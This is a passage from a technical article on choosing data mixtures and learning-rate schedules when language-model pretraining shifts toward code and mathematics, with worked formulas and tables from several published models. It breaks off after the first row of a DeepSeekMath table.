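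An invented example with a single weight, w, shows why the amount matters. Suppose that the model predicts general text best when w is 0, with a loss w² ÷ 2 above the minimum, and predicts specialised text best when w is 1, with a loss (1 − w)² ÷ 2 above the minimum. With a specialised share of R, training minimises the weighted average

(1 − R) × w² ÷ 2 + R × (1 − w)² ÷ 2

which is lowest at w = R. Loss on general text therefore settles R² ÷ 2 above its minimum. That is 0.50 with no general text, 0.405 with 10% and 0.245 with 30%. The weight stays at R however long the stage lasts, so the general text puts a ceiling on the harm. In a real model, general and specialised text conflict over only some of the weights, so a little general text can prevent a larger part of the damage than it does here.

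Small experiments support this account. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model of 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another. When the later training included examples of earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, it forgot none of the earlier tasks. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge with a replay share of only 10%. The researchers also compared two ways of choosing replay text. Both supplied about the same number of tokens, but one led to noticeably less forgetting. They infer that replay text should cover a wide range of facts.

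A larger replay share usually gives a better balance between performance on old and new data. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) trained models on one text collection and then on either a similar one or German web pages. Models with more replay had a lower average loss across the old and new data. With 50% replay, they matched or beat models trained on both collections from the start. The average loss counts old and new data equally, so a developer who cares more about one would choose a different share.

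### Removing general text altogether

Hui and colleagues compared three mixtures before choosing the one for Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows the results at 7 billion parameters, followed by scores for the finished coder and Qwen's published scores for its general model, Qwen2.5-7B. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Code | General text | Mathematics | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
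| Trial | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42.8 | 58.3 | 23.8 |
| Trial | 85% | 10% or 15% | 5% | 56.8 | 70.0 | 52.5 |
| Trial | 70% | 20% | 10% | 62.9 | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| Finished Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 68.0 | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | – | 74.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 |

Hui and colleagues give the middle ratio as 85:10:5 in their text, but their table lists 15% general text. The figures in the table add up to 105%, so 10% is more likely to be correct.

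The model trained only on code scored 20.1 points lower on MMLU than the model trained with 20% general text, 15.2 lower on HellaSwag and 28.1 lower on the Chinese exams in C-Eval. Moving from the all-code mixture to the middle one raised MMLU by 14.0 points and HellaSwag by 11.7, while the next step added only 6.1 and 3.5. If the gains kept shrinking at this rate, a mixture with 30% general text would add fewer than three more points on MMLU, but Hui and colleagues did not train one. The share of mathematics increased along with the general text and probably explains some of the MMLU gain. It is less likely to explain the gain on HellaSwag, which tests everyday commonsense.

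The all-code model gained very little programming ability in return for this damage. It averaged 49.8% on common programming tests, against 48.3% for the model with 70% code, and scored 40.3% against 38.3% on BigCodeBench, a harder test. Hui and colleagues write that the 70% mixture outperformed the others, which is true of the average over all their tests but not of programming alone.

Another experiment, on the diffusion language model Steerling-8B, had a similar outcome. Diffusion language models learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) pre-trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, about 9% of them mathematics or code. They then trained four copies of the final checkpoint on 10 billion tokens each, with a different mixture for each copy. The shares below are calculated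 from their token counts, and the scores are percentages.

| Mixture | Specialised share | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 29.8 | 67.3 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 14.0 | 4.9 |
| Balanced | 21% | 41.6 | 69.3 | 49.7 | 61.6 | 32.8 | 3.7 |
| Code-augmented | 30% | 41.6 | 69.3 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics-heavy | 50% | 37.6 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 61.6 | 44.1 | 3.7 |
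| Code only | 100% | 30.3 | 63.0 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The code-only copy did worst on every test except programming. Its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell by 4.3 points after only 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's earlier training. In return, it solved only two more of the 164 HumanEval programming problems than the starting checkpoint.

The other three copies' gains over the checkpoint are weak evidence about the effect of their mixtures, because the trials also corrected a mistake in the training schedule. Madsen and colleagues had hidden too many tokens late in pre-training, which had lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best. When they trained on the code-augmented mixture but kept hiding about 80% of the tokens, MMLU was 28.0%, compared with 41.6% under the corrected schedule. The correction therefore explains most of the recovery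 on MMLU. The four copies can still be compared with one another, because all of them had the same correction and the same number of tokens. Madsen and colleagues adopted the code-augmented mixture, the only one to improve on the checkpoint in every test, adjusted its proportions slightly, and trained on 150 billion tokens of it.

### Whether 20% general text is enough

A 20% share of ordinary text was not enough to preserve Qwen2.5-Coder's general scores. After training on 5.2 trillion tokens of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, and then about 300 billion tokens of long code documents, the 7-billion-parameter coder still scored below Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU and HellaSwag. The mixture contained more than 20% ordinary language, because its code portion included tutorials, documentation and blog posts from the web.

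The finished coder nevertheless scored 5.1 points higher on MMLU and 19.4 points higher on GSM8K than the trial model with the same mixture. Hui and colleagues do not give the length, learning rate or starting checkpoint of the trials, so the reason is unclear. Perhaps general scores fall early in a specialised stage and partly recover later, in which case a short trial would exaggerate the harm.

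Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, kept the same proportion of general text and reported large gains in general ability. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes the company's coding model, Ling-Coder-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, 2.75 billion of them active for each token. The developers started from a checkpoint of a general model, Ling-Lite, that had been trained on about 7 trillion tokens of mostly natural language, and trained it on 3.2 trillion more in three stages.

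| Stage | Tokens | Code | Mathematics | General text | Raw source code as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 billion | 70% | 10% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 1.7 trillion | 65% | 15% | 20% | 49% |
| Annealing | 630 billion | 60% | 20% | 20% | 24% |

The last column is the share of code multiplied by the fraction of it that was raw source code. Ant Group's developers lowered that fraction from 94% to 40% because they had observed that too much raw code tends to harm natural-language understanding. They replaced it with web pages about programming, notebooks and, in the annealing stage, many synthetic questions and answers. The specialised share stayed at 80% throughout, but the later stages contained much more explanation than the first.

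MMLU rose from 60.0% at the starting checkpoint to 67.6%, and BBH from 51.5% to 69.3%. On the Chinese exams, C-Eval rose from 62.2% to 74.8% and CMMLU from 62.5% to 75.5%. The developers attribute the average gain of over 12 points to keeping at least 20% natural language.

The comparison does not support that explanation. The starting checkpoint had trained on 3.2 trillion fewer tokens and had not gone through the final fall in learning rate, which usually raises scores. Ling-Lite's scores after 9 trillion tokens would have been a much better baseline, though still not as good as a control run. The developers also did not train a version with 10% or 40% general text, so they could not tell whether 20% was responsible for the gain. The four general tests are exams and BBH, and the extra mathematics and synthetic questions were likely to raise scores on them. The developers did not publish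 results for closed-book facts or commonsense, where scores fell for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

Ant Group did use control runs to decide whether to accept new code datasets. For each one, the developers trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter checkpoint for the same number of tokens, one on the old data and one on an even mixture of old and new. They accepted the dataset only if the second copy did better on programming tests. They could also have tested both copies on TriviaQA with very little extra compute.

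### Stages with 30% to 50% mathematics

The four Steerling mixtures also give some idea of what happens at moderate shares. The mathematics-heavy copy, with more than twice the specialised share of the balanced copy, scored 11.3 points higher on GSM8K and 4.0 points lower on MMLU, while HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande changed by at most 1.2 points. Both mixtures had about the same amount of web text. The mathematics replaced Wikipedia, academic papers and Flan, an instruction collection built from existing tests, so the MMLU loss may come from less practice with exam-style questions. The balanced and code-augmented copies have identical published scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, which is unusual and may be a copying error, so the comparison between those two copies deserves little weight.

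*Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) tested a late increase in mathematics on an ordinary next-token model with 8 billion parameters. After 9 trillion tokens of training, the researchers raised mathematics to 30% of the mixture and scaled down every other dataset to fill the remaining 70%. They did this with mathematics from each of four collections, once for 100 billion tokens and once for 300 billion. For every collection except OpenWebMath, they used a smaller, usually more selective version in the shorter run and a larger version in the longer one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

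| Mathematics collection | MMLU, 100 billion tokens | STEM part | MMLU, 300 billion tokens | STEM part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 65.6 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| MegaMath | 66.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 59.9 |
| FineMath | 66.7 | 61.6 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 67.6 | 62.7 | 68.2 | 64.3 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues write that their collection improves general performance on MMLU, meaning relative to the other three collections. They did not publish the starting checkpoint's score or train a control on the unchanged mixture, so the table cannot show whether 30% mathematics raised or lowered the MMLU score.

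The quality of the mathematics matters. At the same 30% share, the best and worst collections differed by 1.9 points on MMLU after 100 billion tokens and by 3.0 after 300 billion, more than chance would explain. On the STEM part, the gaps were 3.8 and 5.1 points, so much of the difference probably lies in exam questions on technical subjects. Repetition may also have contributed. OpenWebMath has only 14.7 billion tokens, so the longer run went through it about six times, and it scored no higher on MMLU than the shorter run. None of the tests measured commonsense or factual recall.

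Adding science data to mathematics and code may also affect general results. *PRISM* (2026) mid-trained Granite-3.3 8B on mathematics alone, on mathematics and code, and on mathematics, code and science. The science data raised the model's GPQA score from 19.0 to 29.1, while its programming scores barely changed. The paper concludes that a balance of all three gave the best trade-off between domain reasoning and general capabilities.

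### The critical mixture ratio

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to calculate the share in *CMR Scaling Law*. They trained four models from scratch, with 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of general data (44% Chinese text, 36% English text and 20% code). They then trained each model on 20 billion more tokens, a mix of the same general data and finance text such as news, regulations and company announcements. For the smallest model, they repeated the experiment with academic papers. The specialised share, R, is the fraction of finance text or papers in the mix, and code counts as general data.

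The method works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, ε, for the rise in loss on held-out general data. Gu and colleagues used 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token.
2. Train copies of the checkpoint with several values of R for the same number of tokens, and measure the general loss of each at the end.
3. Fit the curve L(R) = αR^s + β to those losses, where α, s and β are constants.
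4. Keep the shares for which L(R) is no higher than L₀ + ε, where L₀ is the general loss before the stage.
5. Discard any share for which the loss is still moving the wrong way when the stage ends. The remaining shares are the feasible ones.
6. Take the largest feasible share, which is the critical mixture ratio.

Leaving step 5 aside for a moment, the largest share within the tolerance is the value of R at which the curve reaches L₀ + ε:

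αR^s + β = L₀ + ε

R = ((L₀ + ε − β) ÷ α)^(1/s)

Suppose, with invented constants, that L₀ is 2.00, α is 0.12, s is 2 and β is 1.99. Here β is slightly below L₀ because a model that continued on general data alone would improve a little. With a tolerance of 0.05, the largest share is √(0.06 ÷ 0.12), or 71%. With a tolerance of 0.02 it is √(0.03 ÷ 0.12), or 50%, and with no tolerance it is 29%. The largest share therefore depends heavily on the tolerance, which the developer has to pick. Gu and colleagues set theirs by looking at their results, and write that the right value depends on how much the developer needs to preserve general ability.

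Step 5 depends on how the losses change during the stage. Gu and colleagues found that domain loss falls throughout, while general loss usually rises at first and then falls. A likely reason is that the new text has large gradients while the model is still bad at predicting it. As the model learns, those gradients shrink and the general text has more influence on the updates. A share is feasible if, before the stage ends, the training reaches a point after which

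change in domain loss + λ × change in general loss ≤ 0

where λ is the weight on general ability. Gu and colleagues used values of λ from 100 to 7,000. With so much weight on general loss, the condition nearly amounts to requiring that general loss has passed its peak.

For finance text, the critical ratio rose with model size, from 29.8% at 460 million parameters to 34.9% at 940 million, 41.4% at 1.6 billion and 47.8% at 3.1 billion. For academic papers, it was 36.7% at 460 million. Gu and colleagues attribute the higher ratio for papers to the model's earlier training, because papers made up about 10% of the general data and finance text made up less.

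### Why the published limit is near one third

The limit of about one third for the smallest models comes almost entirely from the condition on the loss curve rather than the tolerance. Gu and colleagues published the constants of the curves they fitted for each share, so a reader can calculate how far general loss rose and when it would peak. The table gives these values for the 460-million-parameter model, along with the finance loss they measured at the end of the stage.

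| Share of finance text | Rise in general loss after 20 billion tokens | Tokens until general loss peaks | Finance loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.008 | about 16 billion | 1.556 |
| 33% | 0.011 | about 23 billion | 1.539 |
| 50% | 0.017 | about 47 billion | 1.512 |
| 75% | 0.032 | about 100 billion | 1.484 |
| 100% | 0.149 | never | 1.463 |

At a 25% share, general loss peaks before the stage ends at 20 billion tokens, and at 33% it peaks just afterwards, so the critical ratio falls in between. Yet the rise in general loss stays well within the tolerance of 0.05 at every share up to 75%. Gu and colleagues put it at under 0.02 for these shares, a little lower than their fitted curve implies for this model. If a developer defines the critical ratio by the tolerance alone, the limit in this experiment is somewhere above 75%.

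The table also supports the idea that a small share of general text prevents most of the rise in general loss. Cutting finance text from 100% to 75% reduces that rise by nearly four fifths and raises finance loss by only 0.022. Cutting it further to 50% raises finance loss by another 0.028 and lowers general loss by only 0.015. A developer who cared equally about the two losses would therefore choose 75% over both 50% and 100%.

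A fitted curve can be badly wrong outside the range of shares it was fitted to. Gu and colleagues left out the 100% run when they fitted L(R). A power law through the rises at 25% and 75% predicts a rise of about 0.05 at 100%, a third of the actual rise. A developer who ran trials only at shares between 20% and 70% should not use the resulting curve to justify a share of 90%.

### How developers reach 70%

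Xiaomi and DeepSeek both trained on data that was about 70% mathematics and code, far above the limits that Gu and colleagues calculated. Several differences could explain the gap, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

Model size is the best-tested factor. The critical ratio rose with every increase in size, by about 6.5 points per doubling on average. At that pace, it would be about 55% for a 7-billion-parameter model and would reach 70% only above 30 billion parameters. This is a guess from four small models, and Gu and colleagues write that their method cannot yet predict the critical ratio for a large model from small ones. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) also warns that a ratio chosen for one model size or training budget may not be best for another. Size alone probably does not close the gap for MiMo-7B.

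Mathematics and code are usually well represented in the first stage, unlike finance text in these experiments. A model that already predicts code fairly well needs to change less when the share of code goes up. The only direct evidence for this is the comparison of papers and finance, in which the more familiar domain had a limit 6.9 points higher, but it covers one model size and two domains that also differ in other ways. Gu and colleagues did not raise the share of code, although their general data was 20% code, so their limits do not apply directly to a stage that adds code.

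Real late stages are also much longer, and the condition on the loss curve is easier to meet in a longer stage. Gu and colleagues fitted another formula to predict the critical ratio from the length of the stage. For a stage of 50 billion tokens, it gives 52% for their smallest model and 60% for their largest. DeepSeek's 70% stage lasted 6 trillion tokens and Xiaomi's 4 trillion, so general loss had far more time to peak and fall.

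Gu and colleagues did not train any model beyond 20 billion tokens, so any estimate for a longer stage is an extrapolation. They suggest that the limit would approach 100% with unlimited training, but their formulas give conflicting results. The formula for the smallest model passes 100% at about 220 billion tokens, which is impossible, while the one for the largest never goes above 84%. A falling general loss is also limited evidence that general ability is preserved. Even with 6 trillion tokens in which to recover, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 4 to 6 points lower on closed-book facts than DeepSeek's general model.

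Developers also judge a stage by test scores, whereas Gu and colleagues measured only loss. Either measure can worsen while the other does not. A rise of 0.02 in general loss may leave MMLU unchanged, especially if the new data includes exam-like questions, so a developer who goes by test scores could accept a share that is too high under the loss criterion.

A small rise in average loss can also hide a serious decline in knowledge. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in general text are names, dates and other facts that the model can only predict from memory, and that their loss rises by 1.0 while the loss on the other 98% stays the same. Average loss then rises by only 0.02, well within a tolerance of 0.05, but the typical probability of the right fact falls to about 37% of its former value. This example is hypothetical, but DeepSeek's results, in which exam scores held steady and recall weakened,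 are consistent with something like it.

*Replay on Demand* (2026) gives some evidence that loss is still a useful signal. Its method adds general text when the model's loss on that text rises above the original model's. This substantially reduced forgetting on tasks compared with training on no general text. The researchers note that the method can only respond to forgetting that raises the loss on this text, so its success depends on how well the text represents the abilities that matter.

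*Replay on Demand* reports both the rise in general loss and the drop in task accuracy for the methods it compares. Hui and colleagues varied the share but published only test scores, while Gu and colleagues varied it but published only losses. A developer with a checkpoint and enough compute for a few short runs could measure both general loss and task accuracy, set one tolerance for average general loss and another for accuracy on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, and choose the largest share that satisfies both. Both tolerances should be set relative to a control run. Gu and colleagues instead compared each run with the checkpoint from before the stage.

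## Deciding when to switch and at what learning rate

The harm that a 70% stage does to general ability depends on its share of mathematics and code, how much general text came before it, how long it lasts and how far each update still moves the weights. Developers have raised the share as early as a fifth of the way through a run and as late as nine tenths. Most changed the learning rate at about the same time, so their results rarely show which change mattered.

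### Calculating the cumulative share

For a run with several stages,

cumulative share = (T₁ × s₁ + T₂ × s₂ + …) ÷ (T₁ + T₂ + …)

where T is the number of tokens in a stage and s is its specialised share.

The learning-rate schedule in *MiMo* gives the length of each of MiMo-7B's training stages. Stage 1 lasted about 17.8 trillion tokens, during which the learning rate rose for 84 billion, stayed at its peak for 10.2 trillion and fell for 7.5 trillion. Stage 2 lasted 4 trillion tokens and stage 3 lasted 2 trillion. The three stages add up to 23.8 trillion, about 1.2 trillion less than the stated total of roughly 25 trillion.

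Xiaomi has not published the specialised share of stage 1. If it was 20%, and the share stayed at 70% through stages 2 and 3, the cumulative share is

(17.8 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.70) ÷ 23.8 = 7.8 ÷ 23.8 = 33%

The cumulative share depends heavily on the share of mathematics and code assumed for stage 1, because that stage is three quarters of the run. Assuming 10% instead of 20% gives a cumulative share of 25%, and assuming 30% gives 40%. Adding the missing 1.2 trillion tokens to stage 1 at 20% lowers the cumulative share by less than a percentage point.

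The same assumption makes DeepSeek-Coder-V2 easier to compare with MiMo-7B. Both models were trained on about 4.2 trillion specialised tokens after the switch. DeepSeek switched 41% of the way through its run, after 3.4 trillion tokens of general text, and finished with a cumulative specialised share of about 49%. Xiaomi switched MiMo-7B at 75%, after 14.2 trillion tokens of general text. It also switched late when training its larger model, MiMo-V2-Flash, about 81% of the way through the run.

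With two stages, a developer can turn the formula round and calculate when to switch. If C is the cumulative share that the developer wants, the fraction of the run to spend in the first stage is

(s₂ − C) ÷ (s₂ − s₁)

Suppose the first stage has 15% mathematics and code and the second has 70%. For mathematics and code to make up 30% of all the training data, the switch must come (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.15), or 73%, of the way through the run. For 40%, it must come 55% of the way through. This calculation leaves out the order of the data and the learning rate in each stage, which also affect the model.

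### Why the learning rate at the switch matters

MiMo-7B's learning rate peaked at 0.000107 and had fallen to 0.00003 by the start of the 70% stage. Xiaomi used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent typical size, so step size depends mainly on the learning rate. An update in the 70% stage therefore moved the weights about 28% as far as an update at the peak.

Summing the learning rate over the tokens in each stage gives a rough measure of how far that stage could move the weights. Stages 2 and 3 contained 25% of MiMo-7B's tokens but only about 10% of the summed learning rate. This measure understates the influence of late data, because many steps at a high rate cancel one another out, while steps at a low rate mostly point the same way. Even so, Xiaomi's 4 trillion tokens at 70% math and code could move the weights no further than about 1.1 trillion tokens at the peak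 rate would have.

A low learning rate has two separate effects. It slows the model's adaptation to the new mixture, so the model forgets more slowly but also learns mathematics and code more slowly. It also reduces the random movement in the weights that comes from training on one small batch at a time, which usually improves scores on everything. In a long stage, a low rate only delays the damage to general ability, so the mixture still needs enough general text to limit that damage.

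Xiaomi's schedule is unusual because the learning rate did most of its falling before the switch. Many developers save their best mathematics and code for the period when the rate is falling, since loss drops fastest then. Xiaomi trained on the broad first-stage mixture for 7.5 trillion tokens of that period, so general text got most of the benefit. The rate then stayed constant throughout the 70% stage and for the first 1.5 trillion tokens of stage 3, before a last drop to 0.00001 over 500 billion tokens. This order probably protects general ability better than switching at the peak learning rate, but Xiaomi published no comparison.

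### Six published schedules

Two more models made switches that their developers documented in detail. *CRYSTAL* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for language and code, trained on data that was 5% code, then 63% code, and finally code with only a little general text. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 654-million-parameter model that the carmaker Xpeng built to run inside cars and robots.

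The table compares these with four other schedules. Soofi S is the German-English model that Droste and colleagues released in July 2026. The shares include only code and mathematics, or only code for Crystal. Some entries give just the direction of the change.

| Model | Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Specialised share | Learning rate | Rate at the start, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
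| MiMo-7B | 1 | 17.8 | unpublished | 0.000107, falling to 0.00003 | 100% |
| | 2 | 4.0 | about 70% | 0.00003 | 28% |
| | 3 | 2.0 | probably about 70% | 0.00003, falling to 0.00001 | 28% |
| Crystal | 1 | 0.345 | 5% | 0.012, falling to 0.0087 | 100% |
| | 2 | 0.927 | 63% | 0.0088, falling to 0.00014 | 73% |
| | 3 | 0.1 | about 90% | 0.002, falling to 0.0002 | 17% |
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 6.0 | 10% | 0.0005 | 100% |
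| | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0.0005 | 100% |
| | 3 | 2.0 | about 10% mathematics, plus code | 0.0005 | 100% |
| | 4 | 1.0 | 38% | 0.0005, falling to 0 | 100% |
| IronLLM | 1 | 4.2 | small | 0.0004 | 100% |
| | 2 | 1.0 | higher | 0.0004 | 100% |
| | 3 | 1.0 | highest | 0.0004, falling to 0 | 100% |
| ZGCM-1 | 1 | 0.99 | lower | 0.0002 | 100% |
| | 2 | 3.20 | higher | 0.0002 | 100% |
| | 3 | 0.60 | about 40% | 0.0001 | 50% |
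| Soofi S | 1 | 20.0 | 20.6% | 0.001 | 100% |
| | 2 | 5.0 | 21.6% | 0.001, falling to 0.00001 | 100% |
| | 3 | 1.58 | 21.6% | 0.00001 | 1% |

The raw learning rates are not comparable between models because Crystal was trained with a method that rescales the rate for each layer, ZGCM-1 was trained with a different optimiser, and the models differ in size. The last column is a better guide because it shows each model's rate relative to its own peak.

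Crystal and MiMo-7B are the only two of these models with a known share of mathematics and code above 40%, and their developers raised it in very different ways. Crystal's share rose from 5% to 63% in one step, 27% of the way through the first two stages, while the learning rate was still at 73% of its peak. In SmolLM2 and IronLLM, the share rose in several smaller steps and reached its highest level only as the learning rate fell to zero.

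The specialised share of Soofi S's training mixture depends on how instruction and reasoning data are classified. Code and mathematics barely changed between phases, from 20.6% to 21.6% of the mixture, while English web pages fell from 50.3% to 36.4%. The space went mainly to German, which rose from 7.2% to 15.3%, and to instruction and reasoning data, much of which is mathematics or code. If all the instruction and reasoning data counted as specialised, the specialised share would rise from 34.5% to 41.9%. A developer who copies a published share should therefore check how the original developers classified worked solutions and instructions.

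Droste and colleagues also tested how far the learning rate needs to fall. Loss was still dropping noticeably at the end of the main decay, so they trained for another 1.58 trillion tokens at 1% of the peak rate. They then lowered the rate to zero over 0.3 trillion more tokens, but saw no clear benchmark gain and discarded the result.

### The dip after an abrupt switch

Crystal provides the clearest record of what an abrupt switch does, because Tao and colleagues released checkpoints from the whole run. Within 1,000 steps of the switch, or about 4 billion tokens, accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 71% to 67%. It took roughly 70% of the stage after the switch, about 650 billion tokens, to recover. Scores on most of the other tests also fell at the switch, and most finished higher than before it.

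| Test | After stage 1 (5% code) | After stage 2 (63% code) | After stage 3 (about 90% code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71.6 | 74.4 | 72.0 |
| WinoGrande | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| PIQA | 75.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.8 | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| MMLU | 25.7 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| GSM8K | 2.1 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HumanEval | 7.4 | 23.9 | 28.4 |

The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learning rate fell by 98% during stage 2, and a falling rate raises scores whatever the training data. Stage 1 was also very short, at 345 billion tokens, so the model still had a lot of ordinary language to learn. A control run on the old mixture would surely have improved on HellaSwag too. Crystal's final score is also below the 78.5% that Tao and colleagues measured for Llama 2, a general model trained on more tokens. Tao and colleagues did not test closed-book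 factual recall.

MMLU accuracy rose from chance level to 48.4%, which Tao and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the structure of code may help with language, and write that repeating the stage without any code would show whether it does. Another possibility is that the model learned during stage 2 to answer questions with lettered options, which many models of this size cannot do early in training.

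They also infer from the dip that a more gradual transition might be better. The SmolLM2 schedule is more gradual, and its average knowledge and reasoning scores rose after every stage. But its steps were also much smaller, so the two runs do not show whether a gradual rise to 63% would have avoided the dip.

To detect a dip in general language ability, a developer needs the loss on held-out general text, not the training loss. Code is more predictable than prose, so training loss per token usually drops when the share of code rises, even if the model is getting worse at prose. Droste and colleagues likewise attribute a sharp drop in Soofi S's loss at the start of the second phase to the change of data.

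Crystal's last stage suggests that very high shares of code can harm general language ability. Fourteen of sixteen language scores fell, while HumanEval rose by 4.5 points. Tao and colleagues suspect the sudden cut in general text, but the learning rate is an equally plausible cause. It had decayed to 0.00014 by the end of stage 2 and was reset to 0.002 for stage 3, which could have undone some of the benefit of the decay. After the same instruction tuning, the stage 3 model no longer led the stage 2 model on HumanEval (33.3% against 34.1%), although it was still well ahead on JavaScript problems. Its deficit on HellaSwag grew from 2.4 points before tuning to 3.4 after.

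### Gains from small increases

Ben Allal and colleagues changed SmolLM2's training mixture three times during the run, each time in response to test scores. They report average scores for groups of tests after each stage.

| After stage | Mathematics in the mixture | Knowledge and reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6 trillion tokens) | 0% | 55.5 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 31.5 |
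| 2 (8 trillion) | 5% | 56.8 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 31.3 |
| 3 (10 trillion) | about 10% | 57.5 | 7.3 | 16.8 | 34.7 |
| 4 (11 trillion) | 14% | 60.2 | 22.1 | 23.2 | 36.1 |

Adding 5% mathematics in stage 2 had no significant effect on mathematics scores. Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that they needed a larger and better dataset, and their other trials support this. The 5% came entirely from OpenWebMath, which has 12 billion tokens by their count. Supplying 5% of 2 trillion tokens took about eight passes through it, more than their target of four or five for most datasets. In a separate trial, they trained a checkpoint on 60 billion tokens of OpenWebMath and 40 billion of the old mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero. The model reached only 10% on GSM8K. With FineMath4+, their own more selective collection, it scored at least twice as high.

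The learning rate is a second reason to doubt that the result shows 5% is too little. Stage 2 ran at the peak rate, where gains are hard to see. Mathematics scores tripled in stage 4, when the share rose by only about four points but the rate fell to zero and the best mathematics data entered the mixture. A developer who judges a small increase at the peak rate may therefore reject data that would have helped. A fairer test is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to zero, and then evaluate it.

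General scores also rose at every stage, but the largest gain, 2.8 points, came when the learning rate decayed. As with Crystal, there was no control run to measure what ordinary web text would have added. The developers saw an unexplained spike in loss in stage 3, which returned when they rewound the run and skipped the data around it. Most scores had recovered by the end of the stage.

The smaller versions of SmolLM2, with 135 million and 360 million parameters, did better with a single mixture of high-quality data than with staged training. The mixture included mathematics and educational code from the start.

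### Switching when general scores level off

One way to time the switch is to wait until further training on general text brings little gain. *ZGCM-1* gives this as a reason for moving to its final mixture. The developers tested 54 checkpoints from the first two stages on 1,425 questions from MMLU, 1,004 from HellaSwag and between 50 and 200 from each of the other tests. They averaged five neighbouring checkpoints at a time.

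| Test | Around 1.0 trillion tokens | Around 2.5 trillion | Around 3.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| HellaSwag | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 57.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| PIQA | 64.8 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |

MMLU gained about 5.7 points per trillion tokens over the first interval and 1.9 over the second, so it was levelling off. HellaSwag's gains slowed from about 6.6 points to 3.2, and PIQA's did not slow at all. Switching as soon as MMLU levelled off would have given up further gains in commonsense. A developer who switches when scores level off should wait for the general test that levels off last, which will often be a test of commonsense or closed-book facts.

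All of these scores rose during the second stage, although it contained more mathematics and code than the first. That is reassuring about a moderate increase in their share, but the model was still early in its training when the stage began, and there was no control run.

The effect of the final 0.6 trillion tokens, about 20% code and 20% mathematics, is harder to judge. The developers gave each checkpoint they tested a quick instruction tuning and found that MMLU rose from 44.2% before this stage to 72.6% after it. But the untuned model had already scored about 59.5% on their subset of MMLU before the stage began, so the 44.2% score understated the model's knowledge. The final stage also included instruction data, and the last checkpoint received three passes of tuning where earlier ones had received two. Much of the 28-point gain may therefore come from better use of knowledge the model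 already had.

### Keeping other languages when web text shrinks

Cutting general text can weaken a model's command of a language as well as its knowledge of a subject. Web pages are the main source of Chinese in many mixtures, while code and mathematics are mostly in English. When Xpeng's developers reduced web text in the second and third stages of IronLLM, they kept or raised the Chinese proportion of the web text and held the Chinese proportion of each other kind of data steady. Yang and colleagues report that good Chinese data substantially improved Chinese scores without lowering English ones.

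The rule works only if it covers every kind of text. If web text falls from 80% of the mixture to 40%, and 30% of it is Chinese in both stages, Chinese web text falls from 24% of all tokens to 12%. The total share of Chinese stays at 30% only if 30% of the mathematics and other material is Chinese too. Even then, more of the Chinese is about technical subjects, and the model sees less everyday Chinese.

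Yang and colleagues publish scores for the finished base model but not for each stage. The finished model beat three models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters on TriviaQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but two of the three, both Qwen models, beat it on the Chinese exams C-Eval and CMMLU. These scores do not show whether the Chinese rule worked, because the companies also used different amounts of Chinese text throughout training.

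The developers also delayed one kind of general text, reducing the amount of very specialised documents, such as research papers, in stage 1. In their experiments, these documents seemed to be hard for a small model to learn from early in training and could harm general language performance.

### What the order of data changes

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether the order of code and mathematics matters. The researchers continued training copies of a general model of 1.3 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of mathematics. Some copies were trained on code first and then mathematics, and another was trained on the two mixed.

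| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
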